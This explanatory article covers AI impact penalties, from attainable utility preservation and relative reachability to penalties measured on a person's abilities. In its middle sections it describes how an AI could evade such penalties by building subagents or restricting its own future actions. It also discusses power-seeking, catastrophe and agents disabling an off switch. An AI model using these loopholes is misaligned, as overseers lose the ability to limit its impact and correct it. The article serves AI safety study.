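# Limiting an AI's effect on a person's ability to achieve goals: symmetric penalties and one-sided floors

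## How impact penalties measure the ability to achieve goals

An impact penalty is an amount that designers subtract from an AI system's reward when its actions change the world more than its task requires. Researchers developed these penalties for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to collect numerical reward, usually by trial and error. The best-known versions measure the ability to achieve many different goals, rather than counting broken or displaced objects. For each goal, they compare this ability after the AI acts with what it would have been otherwise. The two original methods, attainable utility preservation and relative reachability, measure the AI's own ability, while a later group of proposals measures a person's. In both cases, designers also have to decide whether to penalize every change in ability or only losses.

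Impact penalties address the problem of side effects. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) illustrates this problem with a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over, because its reward doesn't depend on the vase. The designers can add a penalty for breaking vases, but the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and nobody can list every such accident in advance.

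One remedy is to penalize change in general. Amodei and colleagues considered penalizing the distance between the room's present state and its initial state, but rejected this as naive because the robot would resist all change, including natural processes and the actions of other people. They suggested comparing the future under the robot's actual behavior with the future in which it stays passive. That comparison still requires a measure of difference. Counting how many things moved would treat a box that someone can easily push back the same as a box stuck in a corner for good, while a measure of ability would distinguish the two.

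### States, rewards and values

A *state* is a description of the situation at one moment, such as the positions of the robot, the box and the vase. An *action* is something the robot can do in a state, and it determines the probability of each possible next state. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. A *reward function* expresses a goal by assigning a number to each state, or to each action in a state. For example, a function that assigns 1 when the vase reaches its shelf expresses the goal of putting it there.

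*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) defines the *value* of a state under a policy as the expected sum of the rewards an agent collects by following the policy from that state. Researchers who study impact penalties usually also discount later rewards, multiplying each reward by a discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives after three steps is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729 now.

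A *Q-value*, written Q(s, a), is the expected discounted reward from taking action a in state s and then following the best policy for a given goal. Action a may itself be bad for that goal.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) uses the term *attainable utility* for the value of a state under the best policy for a given reward function. This is the expected value someone would get for a goal if they pursued it from the present state. A robot that carries boxes all day has an attainable utility for watering the plants, and this falls if the robot crushes the watering can, even if no one was ever going to ask it to water anything. The goals designers use to measure ability in this way are called *auxiliary goals*, to distinguish them from the task they assign.

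### Attainable utility preservation

Designers often write the wrong reward function and correct it later, but the correction comes too late if the AI has already destroyed something that the right goal needed. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) is meant to prevent this. Designers cannot protect the right goal directly because they do not yet know how to specify it. But one side effect can hinder many goals, as when spilled paint interferes with every goal that requires a clean floor. Turner and colleagues therefore reasoned that an AI that preserves its ability to achieve many arbitrary goals will often preserve its ability to achieve the correct one.

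The designer supplies a finite set of auxiliary reward functions, numbered 1 to n, and the AI learns the Q-values for each. The AI must also have a *no-op*, the action of doing nothing. The penalty for taking action a in state s is

Penalty(s, a) = |Q₁(s, a) − Q₁(s, no-op)| + … + |Qₙ(s, a) − Qₙ(s, no-op)|

and the AI maximizes, in place of its task reward R, the quantity

R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s).

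The penalty includes a scaling term because the units of reward are arbitrary. Multiplying an auxiliary reward function by ten leaves the goal and the best policy unchanged, but makes the function's contribution to the penalty ten times larger. Turner and colleagues usually set Scale(s) to the sum of the auxiliary Q-values of the no-op, which works when the auxiliary rewards are not negative. They also allowed designers to use the penalty of some mild reference action instead.

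The weight λ (lambda) sets how much the penalty counts against the task, and scaling the penalty makes the size of λ easier to interpret. Suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The AI can then achieve nothing further, so every auxiliary Q-value drops to zero. The penalty therefore equals the scale, which makes the scaled penalty 1 and the AI's net reward 1 − λ. If λ is above 1, that net reward is negative, so the AI will never finish the task.

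An invented example has γ = 0.9 and two auxiliary goals, each of which gives a reward of 1 once, on completion. The first is to put the vase on its shelf, which would take the robot two moves. The second is to reach a charger three moves away, on the far side of the vase. The no-op uses one move and changes nothing, so the goals then take three and four moves in all. If the robot walks into the vase, the first goal becomes impossible and the charger is one square nearer, so reaching it takes three moves in all. If the robot steps aside to go around the vase, the goals take four and five moves in all.

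| Auxiliary goal | Q-value of the no-op | Q-value of walking into the vase | Q-value of stepping aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the vase on its shelf | 0.729 | 0 | 0.656 |
| Reach the charger | 0.656 | 0.729 | 0.590 |

Walking into the vase changes the first value by 0.729 and the second by 0.073, for a penalty of 0.802. The scale is 0.729 + 0.656 = 1.385, so the scaled penalty is about 0.58. The penalty for stepping aside is 0.073 + 0.066 = 0.139, or 0.10 after scaling. With λ = 0.67, the default in *Conservative Agency*, the robot loses about 0.39 of reward for breaking the vase and 0.07 for the first step of the detour. In the unscaled penalty for breaking the vase, 0.073 comes only from the robot moving closer to the charger.

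Ordinary movement is penalized too, because it changes how soon the robot could do other things. Turner and colleagues found that this penalty was substantial when the discount factor γ was low. In one of their gridworlds (small grids on which an agent moves one square at a time), the best value of γ was about 0.996. With that value in the example above, stepping aside incurs a penalty of 0.004 after scaling, and walking into the vase still incurs 0.50.

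It is less clear how to find a good λ. Turner and colleagues suggested starting with a cautious value and lowering it until the AI does useful work. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) objected that a designer who lowers λ in fixed steps may jump from a value at which the AI does nothing to one at which it does harm, because the range in between can be narrow.

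The auxiliary goals can be crude. In the gridworlds, Turner and colleagues drew them at random, thirty by default, and reported that five were enough. A follow-up paper, *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020), tested AUP in SafeLife, a set of much larger worlds in which patterns of cells grow and die by the rules of Conway's Game of Life. This version of AUP dropped the scaling term and divided the penalty by the number of auxiliary goals. It used only one, a reward function derived from a neural network's one-number summary of the screen. On the task with the most unpredictable surroundings, the agent caused 39 percent as many side effects as the same learner without a penalty and collected 111 percent as much reward. On another task, AUP removed only about a quarter of the side effects. The researchers suspect that attainable utilities for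 different goals rise and fall together, so that most kinds of damage change the attainable utility for even one arbitrary goal. This hypothesis fits the results, but they did not test it directly.

### Relative reachability and the general form

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) takes a different approach to the same problem. Earlier safety methods required that an AI stay able to return to its starting state. A penalty based on this requirement reaches its maximum as soon as the AI does anything irreversible, so the penalty for breaking a hundred vases is the same as for breaking one. In the paper's Box gridworld, an agent has to push a box out of its way, either to the right, where it can push the box back, or down into a corner, where the box gets stuck. Even after pushing the box to the right, the agent cannot restore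 the exact earlier state, because it ends up on the other side of the box. Both moves therefore receive the full penalty, and the agent takes the shorter route, pushing the box into the corner.

Relative reachability takes all states into account. The reachability R(y; x) of state x from state y is the expected value of γ raised to the number of steps it takes to get there, under the best policy for getting there. It is 1 if the agent is already in x, near 1 if x is close, and 0 if x is out of reach. The penalty compares the current state with a *baseline*, the state that serves as the standard of comparison, and averages the losses over all M states x:

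(1/M) × Σₓ max(R(baseline; x) − R(current; x), 0)

When the box is in the corner, the agent can't reach any state where the box is elsewhere, so the penalty is now larger than when the box is one square to the right.

Reachability is itself an attainable utility, namely the one for the goal "get to state x". Krakovna and colleagues accordingly wrote both methods as cases of one general form:

Σₓ wₓ × f(Vₓ(baseline) − Vₓ(current))

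In this formula x runs over the sources of value, which may be states to reach or auxiliary reward functions. Vₓ is the value of a state according to x, and wₓ is a weight. The function f turns each difference in value into a charge. For relative reachability the sources are all the states, the weight is 1/M, and f(d) = max(d, 0), which the researchers call truncation. For AUP the sources are the n auxiliary reward functions, the weight is 1/n, and f(d) = |d|, the absolute value. (The original AUP penalty is a sum and not an average, but the scaling term takes care of the difference.)

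The difference d is baseline minus current, so a positive d means that the AI's action has reduced an ability. Truncation penalizes only these losses, which makes the penalty *one-sided*. The absolute value penalizes a gain as much as a loss of equal size, which makes the penalty *symmetric*. In the vase example, truncation would keep the 0.729 for the lost vase and drop the 0.073 for the nearer charger. It would change nothing for stepping aside, which reduces both abilities.

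Designers can combine either choice of f with either method. Krakovna and colleagues tested the absolute value with reachability and truncation with attainable utilities. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses AUP's random goals and its comparison with the no-op, but averages only the decreases. In the paper's simplest gridworld, the shortest path led through a water vat. An agent with no penalty left 4 percent of the vats intact, and an agent with the one-sided penalty left more than 99 percent intact. (The full method adds a term for the interests of another agent.) *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) ranks five objectives by priority for an AI that accepts shutdown and correction. The fourth is a version of AUP that averages the absolute changes in a set of auxiliary utilities, as predicted from the AI's beliefs.

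The choice between truncated and absolute penalties can affect an agent's behavior. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a summary of the early experiments, reports that in one gridworld, agents with truncated penalties disabled an off switch that agents with absolute penalties left alone.

### Three baselines

Designers can also choose the baseline separately, and the literature has mainly used three.

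The *starting-state baseline* is the state of the world when the AI began. A penalty that uses this baseline also penalizes the AI for changes it did not cause. Krakovna and colleagues built a gridworld in which a conveyor belt carries a sushi dish to a hungry person. Agents with this baseline and an ability-based penalty took the dish off the belt to stop the person from eating it.

The *inaction baseline* is the state the world would be in now if the AI had done nothing since the start. It solves the sushi problem, because the person eats the sushi in that history too. But it can reward *offsetting*, which means undoing a task's good effect afterwards to return to the baseline. Suppose an agent earns its reward by taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. Without the agent, the vase would have broken, so the intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. The agent therefore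 collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt.

The *stepwise inaction baseline* is the state that would have followed if the AI had done nothing in its latest step, with all its earlier actions unchanged. The penalty counts each action once, when the AI takes it, and the AI gains nothing by reversing it later. The AUP formula uses this baseline in its Q(s, no-op) term.

A one-step comparison can miss slow effects. If the AI puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole a moment later, and by the time it breaks, the breakage is part of the new baseline. The usual fix is an *inaction rollout*. The AI simulates doing nothing for several more steps, once from the state after its action and once from the baseline, and compares the values along the way or at the end.

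Stepwise inaction has two weaknesses that rollouts do not fix. First, doing nothing is not always safe. Krakovna and colleagues pointed out that if an AI is driving a car on a winding road, the no-op leads to a crash, so the penalty would not penalize the AI for spilling coffee in the car. Second, some offsetting is desirable, but the baseline gives no credit for it. Lindner and colleagues discuss a robot that opens the front door to go shopping when the wind could blow in and knock over a vase. With the stepwise baseline and rollouts, the robot is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, and closing the door behind it does not reduce that penalty. They regard offsetting as an unsolved problem and call for a new baseline.

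### Whose values the formulas contain

Every V and Q in AUP and relative reachability is calculated for the AI, and the best policy in each definition is the best one the AI could follow with its own actions, from its own position. Turner and colleagues state in the 2020 paper that they neither assume nor model that another agent is present. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) likewise describes the futures that AUP protects as "the agent's own options". Both original methods are therefore *AI-measured penalties*, and they count a person in the same room as the robot only as part of the robot's surroundings.

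## Why measure the person's abilities and not the AI's

Measuring the AI's own abilities began as a substitute for measuring people's. When Alex Turner introduced AUP in 2018, he defined impact as a change in people's ability to achieve goals. A formula based on what humanity could attain looked too complicated, so he used the AI's attainable utilities instead, assuming that the AI's ability to achieve goals would roughly match people's. He also thought the substitute led to better behavior. The case for penalties based on people's abilities begins with doubts that the AI's abilities match theirs.

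### Shah's argument

In an online discussion with Turner in 2020, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah explained why the substitution needs a defense. Shah offered the argument as a possible reading of a point that Victoria Krakovna had made. It has four steps:

1. The impact of an event on any agent is the change in that agent's attainable utility.
2. To prevent catastrophe by limiting impact, designers therefore have to penalize the AI for changing a human's attainable utility.
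3. The AI's goal differs from the human's. If it didn't, nobody would need an impact penalty.
4. Designers want the human to stay able to pursue the human's goal, but they are limiting the AI's ability to pursue the AI's goal. Why should this limit protect the human?

Turner had already accepted step 1, and step 3 only describes the situation in which people want impact penalties. Step 2 follows if a catastrophe for people is a collapse in what they can achieve. Because step 4 is a question, the argument shows that anyone who relies on a penalty that measures the AI's abilities needs a further premise connecting those abilities to the human's, but it doesn't prove that such penalties fail.

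That premise has to hold even though the AI may have a different goal from the human and is a different agent, with its own body, position and knowledge. Random auxiliary goals address only the difference in goals, because the formula still scores each one by what the AI could do.

Shah was responding to a version of AUP that used the AI's assigned task as the only auxiliary goal, instead of random goals, and penalized the AI for becoming better able to do that task. Turner proposed this version because he worried that a very capable AI could become much better at its task, and gain power over people, without changing its measured ability to achieve a separate auxiliary goal.

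### Turner's answer: abilities rise and fall together

Daniel Filan, who hosts the AI safety podcast AXRP, asked Turner a similar question in an interview. If a robot breaks a vase, Filan said, the harm seems to be that the owner can no longer display it, and the robot's loss of the vase seems irrelevant. Turner agreed that convenience was a big part of the reason for measuring the robot's abilities, since it is hard to specify which actions a human has available. But he also gave reasons to expect the robot's abilities to change with the person's.

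One reason is that an agent's abilities to achieve different goals often change together. For example, death stops an agent from achieving any of its goals, while greater speed lets it achieve most of them sooner. In *Attainable Utility Preservation* (2020), Turner reasoned that if AUP worked by keeping particular states within reach, it would need many more auxiliary goals in larger worlds. But AUP needed no more auxiliary goals in SafeLife, where one level probably has millions of states, than in the small gridworlds.

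These results are about different goals of the same agent. They don't test whether two different agents' abilities change together, which is what Shah's question requires. In one gridworld, a human stands in the robot's way, and an ordinary learner bumps into the human, who disappears. The AUP agent goes around because removing the human would reduce its own control over the future, and its calculation doesn't include the human's abilities.

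Turner's other reason was that people can correct the robot. If they can always give it the right goal later, and it stays able to achieve that goal, then their prospects for the goal can't fall below what the corrected robot could deliver. Turner added that this works only if the robot's value for a goal also measures the person's value for it, which isn't always true. For example, a robot might be able to drink coffee faster than its owner, but preserving that ability wouldn't help the owner.

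### The catastrophic convergence conjecture

For large-scale harm, Turner relied on a claim about *power*, the ability to achieve goals in general. Writing as TurnTrout (2020), he said in *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture*, "Unaligned goals tend to have catastrophe-inducing optimal policies because ..." A goal is unaligned if at least one of its optimal policies does something people don't want. A catastrophe here means the destruction of people's ability to get what they want.

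The conjecture rests on two claims. The first is that people's long-term attainable utility stays reasonably high as long as they keep control over the future, because with energy, time and resources they can make things better. The second is that, realistically, an AI has a reason to take that control away only if it can use the power for its own goal. An AI that makes paperclips, for example, could make more of them with the resources people use, but it gains nothing from people's misfortune itself. If both claims hold, designers can protect people's abilities just by removing the AI's incentive to gain power, without having to describe people.

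Turner listed several exceptions to the conjecture. An unaligned goal is harmless if doing nothing is the only best policy for it. A goal of hurting people leads to catastrophe without the AI needing more power, and an AI that mismanages a power grid could trigger a nuclear war by accident. The conjecture also covers only a single AI, not the wider effects of many people deploying similar systems. Turner put the probability that the conjecture is true at 70 percent.

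In a comment on Turner's post, Joe Collman objected that the wording is too weak for the conclusion Turner wanted. People teleported to the moon tend to die because they lack oxygen, but they wouldn't necessarily survive if they had it. Similarly, power-seeking may be the usual cause of catastrophe, but other causes could still lead to one after designers remove it. AUP needs the stronger claim that if the best policy for a non-malicious goal is catastrophic, power-seeking is the reason.

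### Shah's doubt about the link

Shah regarded something close to this conjecture as a candidate for the missing premise, namely that if the AI's power stays low, any other agent, including a human, can pursue its own goal about as well as it could in the AI's absence. He thought that keeping the AI's power low would probably work, but he doubted that the penalty would keep it low unless designers made the penalty so strong that the AI did nothing.

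His reason was that an AI can hardly do a long task without becoming better able to do it. Most steps in a plan are useful because they put the AI in a better position for later steps. The exceptions are actions that earn reward immediately, and an AI restricted to those would be too short-sighted to be useful.

Turner replied with the example of a factory manager who has to make a lot of paperclips this month without increasing production capacity. The manager can still plan ahead and prevent problems. Shah answered that people can follow this instruction because they already have a concept of production capacity, and that even they would run into unclear cases. For example, does it count as an increase if the manager repairs a broken machine, makes the staff work longer hours, or finds a different source of steel that reduces defects? Turner called these good questions and left them for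 later.

Turner and Shah roughly agreed that an AI without much power would leave people's abilities intact, but they disagreed about whether designers can detect a gain in power by calculating the AI's attainable utility.

### Where the two measures part

Two invented cases show how much a penalty based on the AI's abilities can miss. In both, γ is 0.9 and achieving the auxiliary goal gives a one-time reward of 1.

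A delivery robot leaves a stack of crates in a corridor. The robot and a person who walks with a stick are both five moves from a medicine cabinet at the far end. The robot can climb over the crates with one extra move, so its attainable utility for reaching the cabinet falls from 0.9⁵ = 0.590 to 0.9⁶ = 0.531, a loss of 10 percent. The person can't climb over them, so the person's attainable utility falls from 0.590 to 0. With a higher discount factor of γ = 0.996, the robot loses only 0.4 percent, while the person still loses 100 percent.

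Penalties based on the AI's abilities can also be too high. In the earlier vase example, the robot incurred a penalty for stepping aside, even though a person watching from across the room would have lost no ability to achieve their goals.

The other case concerns knowledge. A robot changes the four-digit code on a safe and remembers the new one. Entering a code takes one move, so the robot's attainable utility for opening the safe is 0.9 both before and after, and the penalty is zero. The person, who knew the old code, now has to try up to 10,000 codes. The right one is equally likely to come up at any point, so the person's attainable utility is

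(0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰⁰) / 10,000 ≈ 0.0009.

A penalty measured on the person's abilities will include this loss only if it models the person as not knowing the new code. The usual formulas define attainable utility by the best policy in the actual state, so if the code is 4821, the best policy is to enter 4821, whether or not the person knows it. If designers replace the robot's actions with the person's in such a formula, the person will seem to have lost nothing. To include the loss, they have to restrict the person to policies that use only what the person has seen or been told.

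Turner's point about correction applies to both cases. The robot could climb over the crates and fetch the medicine, and it could tell the person the code. If it reliably does what the person asks, the harm is small. But the person now depends on the robot and on being able to correct it. Some impact penalties failed to ensure that the agent could be corrected in the off-switch gridworld.

Turner himself described other situations in which the measures would differ. In a note he added to *Attainable Utility Preservation* in 2021, he wrote that side effects show up in an AI's auxiliary values when it physically handles nearby objects, but may not when they occur on the other side of the world. His essay on the conjecture gives the more extreme example of a traumatic event that leaves humans unable to get what they want but doesn't affect anyone else, including AIs. Turner pointed out that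 the traumatized people would also be worse at building red cubes and at surviving. This suggests that a penalty based on arbitrary goals can detect damage to people, provided it measures people's ability to achieve those goals.

### Subagents

An AI could also deliberately make its own abilities a misleading measure. Stuart Armstrong (2020) explained in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* how it could do this by building a *subagent*, a second machine that does the task in its place. In his gridworld, the original robot earns its reward when any robot first moves onto a blue button. The penalty depends on how well the original robot could achieve one auxiliary goal, getting any robot onto a red button. The original robot can assemble a subagent from three nearby parts.

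With the stepwise inaction baseline, the robot can avoid the penalty by programming the subagent to do nothing for two turns and then act freely. During construction, the robot's best way to get the red button pressed is still to go there itself, from the same distance as before, so its attainable utility doesn't change. Once the subagent is running, the robot does nothing for the rest of the episode. The penalty compares the robot's action with doing nothing, so it stays at zero whatever the subagent does.

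Inaction rollouts make it harder for the robot to avoid the penalty by using a subagent. Armstrong considered rollouts in which the robot follows some assumed policy. The robot can program the subagent to preserve the robot's abilities while the robot follows that policy, and to act freely as soon as the robot does anything else. This trick fails if the assumed policy is to do nothing, because the robot really is doing nothing and the subagent never gets the signal to act freely. The subagent then faces much the same limits as it would under the full inaction baseline.

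Under that baseline, if the designers penalize gains in the robot's ability, the robot can stay weak while an independent subagent does what the robot may not. A penalty on losses mostly still works. In one version of the gridworld, the robot has to give the subagent its own legs. It then can't reach the red button itself, so it incurs a penalty unless the subagent keeps obeying its orders. Armstrong concluded that subagents undermine AUP much more than they undermine relative reachability, because only AUP tries to limit an AI's power.

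Even without a second machine, the AI can reduce the penalty by restricting its own future actions, because the penalty depends on what the AI could do in the future. For example, a robot that makes itself unable to turn while walking can take a shortcut past the red button without becoming any more able to press it.

Turner agreed that an AI could undermine AUP in this way if it can restrict its own future actions at will. He proposed making the task the only auxiliary goal partly to close this loophole, since an AI that reduced its ability to do the task would defeat its own purpose. Armstrong found a way around that version too. The robot programs the subagent so that if construction finishes on time, the subagent holds the robot back for one turn before starting the task. If construction finishes a turn late, the subagent starts the task immediately. The robot can therefore expect the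 same result whether it keeps building or pauses for a turn, so the penalty for building is zero. The problem had survived several redesigns, which Turner took as evidence, though not strong evidence, that it would be hard to fix.

A penalty that measures the person's abilities doesn't depend on what the robot could do, so the robot can't lower it by weakening itself. If a subagent takes away the person's tools, the person loses as much as if the robot had taken them. Designers also don't have to define "subagent", which is difficult. Armstrong illustrated the difficulty with a boulder the robot has set rolling, which furthers the robot's plan but has no policy of its own. Under this penalty, it's enough to predict what the person could still do with the boulder rolling.

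Under the stepwise baseline, the penalty is zero whenever the robot does nothing, no matter whose abilities the designers measure, because doing nothing is the baseline. The penalty therefore has to capture all the harm when the robot builds the subagent or switches it on, which requires an accurate forecast of the subagent's behavior. With the full inaction baseline or a fixed floor, the person's loss counts for as long as it lasts.

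The robot could also use a counterpart of Armstrong's conditional programming, making a subagent that stays out of the way whenever the person acts on one of the auxiliary goals and interferes otherwise. If the penalty measured the robot's abilities instead, such a rule would never constrain the subagent, because the robot could choose never to pursue an auxiliary goal. But the robot doesn't control which goals the person pursues. The subagent therefore has to stay out of the way if the person's real goal is among the auxiliary goals and the model of the person's behavior is accurate. Otherwise, it can interfere without affecting the penalty.

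### What AI-measured penalties do better

A penalty based on the AI's own abilities doesn't need a model of a human. TurnTrout explained in the discussion below his essay on the conjecture that attainable utility comes from reward, which is a basic part of any reinforcement learning system. Designers can therefore track changes in the AI's abilities without locating a human in its environment. A penalty based on a person's abilities requires the AI to identify the person, work out which actions the person can take, and predict how well the person would use them. A mistake in any of these makes the penalty wrong.

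An AI-measured penalty also applies directly when the AI gains power. If an AI takes control of a thousand unused servers, its attainable utility for many goals rises immediately, and so does a symmetric AI-measured penalty. No person has lost anything yet, so a person-measured penalty stays at zero unless the forecast includes what the AI will do with the servers later, when people may no longer be able to stop it.

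This is why Turner wanted AUP to penalize gains as well as losses. In *Attainable Utility Preservation*, he wrote that penalizing decreases in the AI's abilities prevents side effects, and that penalizing increases keeps people able to correct the AI. The second reason doesn't carry over to a penalty on changes in the person's abilities, because an increase then means that the person has become more able to achieve something.

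### Turner's later warning about rewards and goals

Turner has since become less optimistic about impact penalties for very capable AI. On AXRP, he said that even if designers could set precisely how much impact an AI may have, competition would push firms to allow more and more. He also said that maximizing an objective seemed the wrong way to think about getting the behavior people want from such a system.

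Turner has added a more specific warning to AUP posts on his website. He writes that these posts treat reward functions as specifying goals, a misconception that he says can seriously damage a reader's understanding of how AI works. In 2022, he had argued that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that a trained system need not care about reward itself. For example, if designers reward a robot for putting trash away, it may come to value putting trash away.

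This warning applies to person-measured penalties as much as AI-measured ones. The conjecture and Armstrong's loopholes both concern an AI that looks for the policy with the most reward. If training doesn't produce such an AI, a penalty for reducing people's abilities won't necessarily make the AI care about those abilities. The penalty will only change which behavior the training reinforces, and the AI may behave differently in situations it didn't encounter in training. The warning has less force for a system that calculates the penalty for each possible plan and chooses the plan with the best total. Turner's argument was mainly about policy-gradient methods, which adjust a neural network directly so that rewarded actions become more likely.

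Turner later withdrew one of his arguments, that a system would know nothing about reward early in training and so could hardly learn to seek it. By 2025 he recognized that language models learn about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins. He now considers it more likely than he did in 2022 that a system will seek reward for its own sake, but he still holds that reward functions don't represent goals in realistic settings.

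## What counts as a person's ability to achieve a goal

A person-measured penalty needs a number for how well a person could achieve a goal. For the AI's own attainable utility, the goal and the state are enough to fix this number, because the formulas assume that the AI will follow the best policy available to it. For a person, designers also have to specify how the person would really go about the goal, and what the AI will be doing in the meantime. A person's attainable utility is therefore a function of four things:

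V(g, s, h, r)

Here g is the goal and s is the current state of the world. The term h is the *goal-conditioned human policy*, a model of how a person would act if they had a given goal, including their mistakes, and r is the policy the AI will follow from now on. V is the expected discounted reward for g if the world starts in s, the person acts as h predicts for that goal, and the AI follows r.

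For each auxiliary goal g, the AI calculates what would happen if the person pursued g, whether or not the person has that goal. The modeled person's behavior changes with g, but the AI's policy stays the same because the AI doesn't know which goal the person has.

### The missing key

Suppose the key to a room hangs on a hook in the hall. To get in, a person makes four moves: taking the key, walking to the door, unlocking it and entering. While the person is out, a tidying robot puts the key in one of five closed drawers. Entering the room gives a one-time reward of 1, and γ is 0.99.

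| Goal | Where the key is | What the person does | What the robot does next | Attainable utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter the room | On the hook | Takes it from the hook | Nothing | 0.961 |
| Enter the room | In a drawer | Opens the right drawer at once | Nothing | 0.951 |
| Enter the room | In a drawer | Tries the hook, then searches the drawers | Nothing | 0.923 |
| Enter the room | In a drawer | Tries the hook, then gives up | Nothing | 0 |
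| Enter the room | In a drawer | Tries the hook, then gives up unless someone helps | Hands over the key | 0.951 |
| Enter the room | In a drawer | Opens the right drawer at once | Changes the lock | 0 |
| Sit down in the hall | In a drawer | Sits down | Nothing | 0.990 |

An ideal planner with full information opens the right drawer, which adds one move. By that standard, the robot has reduced the person's attainable utility by only 1 percent. A real person doesn't know that the key has moved. Someone who searches the drawers in random order needs between six and ten moves and loses 4 percent of their attainable utility, while someone who looks only on the hook can't get into the room at all.

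The person's ability depends just as much on what the robot does later. If it hands over the key when the person finds the hook empty, even someone who would have given up gets in after five moves. If it changes the lock before the person reaches the door, knowing the right drawer doesn't help. The result also depends on the choice of goal. Nobody needs the key to sit down in the hall, so a designer who used only auxiliary goals like this would find no loss of ability.

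### Epistemic side effects

The robot made one of the person's beliefs false by moving the key, though it didn't damage anything. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) introduced the term *epistemic side effect* for a change in what people or other agents know or believe that isn't part of the AI's stated objective. A belief has to be true to count as knowledge, so an AI can take away someone's knowledge without changing their beliefs. In this case, the person no longer knows where the key is because they still believe it is on the hook.

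One example is someone who secretly eats the chocolate cake in the fridge while you still plan to have it after dinner. Another is someone who changes your password, much as the robot changed the code on the safe. An AI could also create false beliefs by passing on misinformation or by doing something that onlookers misinterpret. Even a true belief can be harmful. In one example, Bob wrongly believes the mall is closed. His virtual assistant corrects him, so he goes there during a pandemic and gets infected.

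To avoid some of these effects, Klassen and colleagues extended their earlier method for physical side effects. In both versions, the robot finishes its task before the person starts to act, then receives a bonus proportional to the reward the person can expect from the state it leaves behind. The earlier version calculated this reward from the state alone, which works only if the person can see everything. The new version uses V(history, state), where the history is everything the person has observed so far. The history determines what the person will do, and the state determines what happens as a result. Because the person's goal and habits are uncertain, the robot averages over the possibilities, weighted by probability.

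Klassen and colleagues tested this in a small simulated kitchen. The robot takes utensils from a corner cupboard and dishes from a cupboard on the right, cooks a meal, and puts everything away. The person then comes in, not knowing what the robot did and unable to see into closed cupboards. The person loses 1 point for every action they take. The table shows how many extra points the person loses after each of three different robots has used the kitchen.

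| Test | Robot with an unchanged reward | Robot that assumes the person sees everything | Robot that models what the person has seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: person needs dishes | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| B: person needs utensils | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C: person needs dishes, checks only one cupboard | Cannot finish | 0 | 0 |
| D: wet floor with a warning sign | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| E: expired food in a cupboard | 8 | 8 | 0 |

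The robot with the unchanged reward put everything in the corner cupboard because that was fastest. The robot that modeled the person's observations used four extra moves putting each item back where the person would look for it. It also walked around the warning sign, which the other robots knocked over.

The middle column shows why considering the person's interests isn't enough. This robot calculated how well the person would do, but it assumed the person could see everything. Such a person can see that the floor is wet and doesn't need a sign. In test B, the robot moved the utensils to the cupboard that would have been more convenient for someone who knew they were there, but the real person looked in the old place first.

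These results show that the calculation works if the robot has a good model of the person, but the researchers wrote the possible human policies by hand. In *Epistemic Side Effects & Avoiding Them (Sometimes)*, a workshop version of the work, Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith suggested that the robot could build the model itself. It would sample possible reward functions, use reinforcement learning to find a policy for each, and simulate a person following it. The robot would need to know what the person can observe and have actions equivalent to the person's. The simulated person would lack information but otherwise plan well, so the simulation would probably leave out people like the one in test C, who gives up after one cupboard. In the experiment, putting everything back happened to suit that person as well.

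The method also doesn't represent beliefs separately, so it can't easily handle a goal such as finding out where something is. It penalizes a false belief only if the belief reduces the person's expected reward. In test E, the robot closes the cupboard because the person would otherwise see the food, fail to notice that it had expired, and get sick. Such a robot has an incentive to keep people ignorant whenever its model predicts that they would misuse what they learned. Klassen and colleagues call for more realistic models of belief, since people forget things and fail to draw conclusions. They also want clearer principles for when an AI should avoid changing beliefs, because people sometimes consider a false belief acceptable, such as a child's belief in the tooth fairy.

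### What the AI does afterwards

In the kitchen, the robot had finished before the person began, so its later behavior didn't matter, but most robots will still be present while the person acts. If designers assume that the AI will do nothing after its current action, they miss any later interference. In the example with the key, they would calculate 0.951 for the person who knows the right drawer, even if the robot was about to change the lock. The loss would appear in their calculation only once the robot started work on the door. This may be soon enough to protect a lock, but too late if the AI has already gained power that people can't take back, as it might with the thousand servers.

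If designers use the AI's real plans instead, they also count the help it intends to give. The attainable utility of the person who would have given up is then 0.951, close to the 0.961 when the key was on the hook, but the person can now enter the room only with the robot's cooperation. If there is a 10 percent chance that the robot will be out of order, attainable utility falls to 0.9 × 0.951 = 0.856. It would have stayed at 0.961 with the key on the hook.

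People can come to depend on an AI's knowledge in the same way. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) describes a possible future in which people rely completely on AI agents for expertise in fields that people can no longer understand. As long as the agents kept giving good answers, people might be able to achieve as many goals as before, and a calculation that counted those answers would show no loss.

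Designers could calculate each value twice, once with the AI's planned policy and once with an idle AI, and use the lower result. This would reveal both the changed lock and the dependence on the robot. But the AI would get no credit for help it has to keep providing.

### Heitzig and Potham's measure of power

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) gives a detailed measure that includes all four terms. It represents a goal as the set of states in which the person has what they want. For example, the goal of being in the room is the set of all states in which the person is in the room, whatever else is true.

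The *capability* C(s, g) measures how well a person in state s could attain goal g. It has three cases:

- If s is in g, the person has attained the goal and C(s, g) = 1.
- If s is a final state outside g, C(s, g) = 0.
- Otherwise, C(s, g) = γ × the expected value of C(s′, g), where s′ is the next state.

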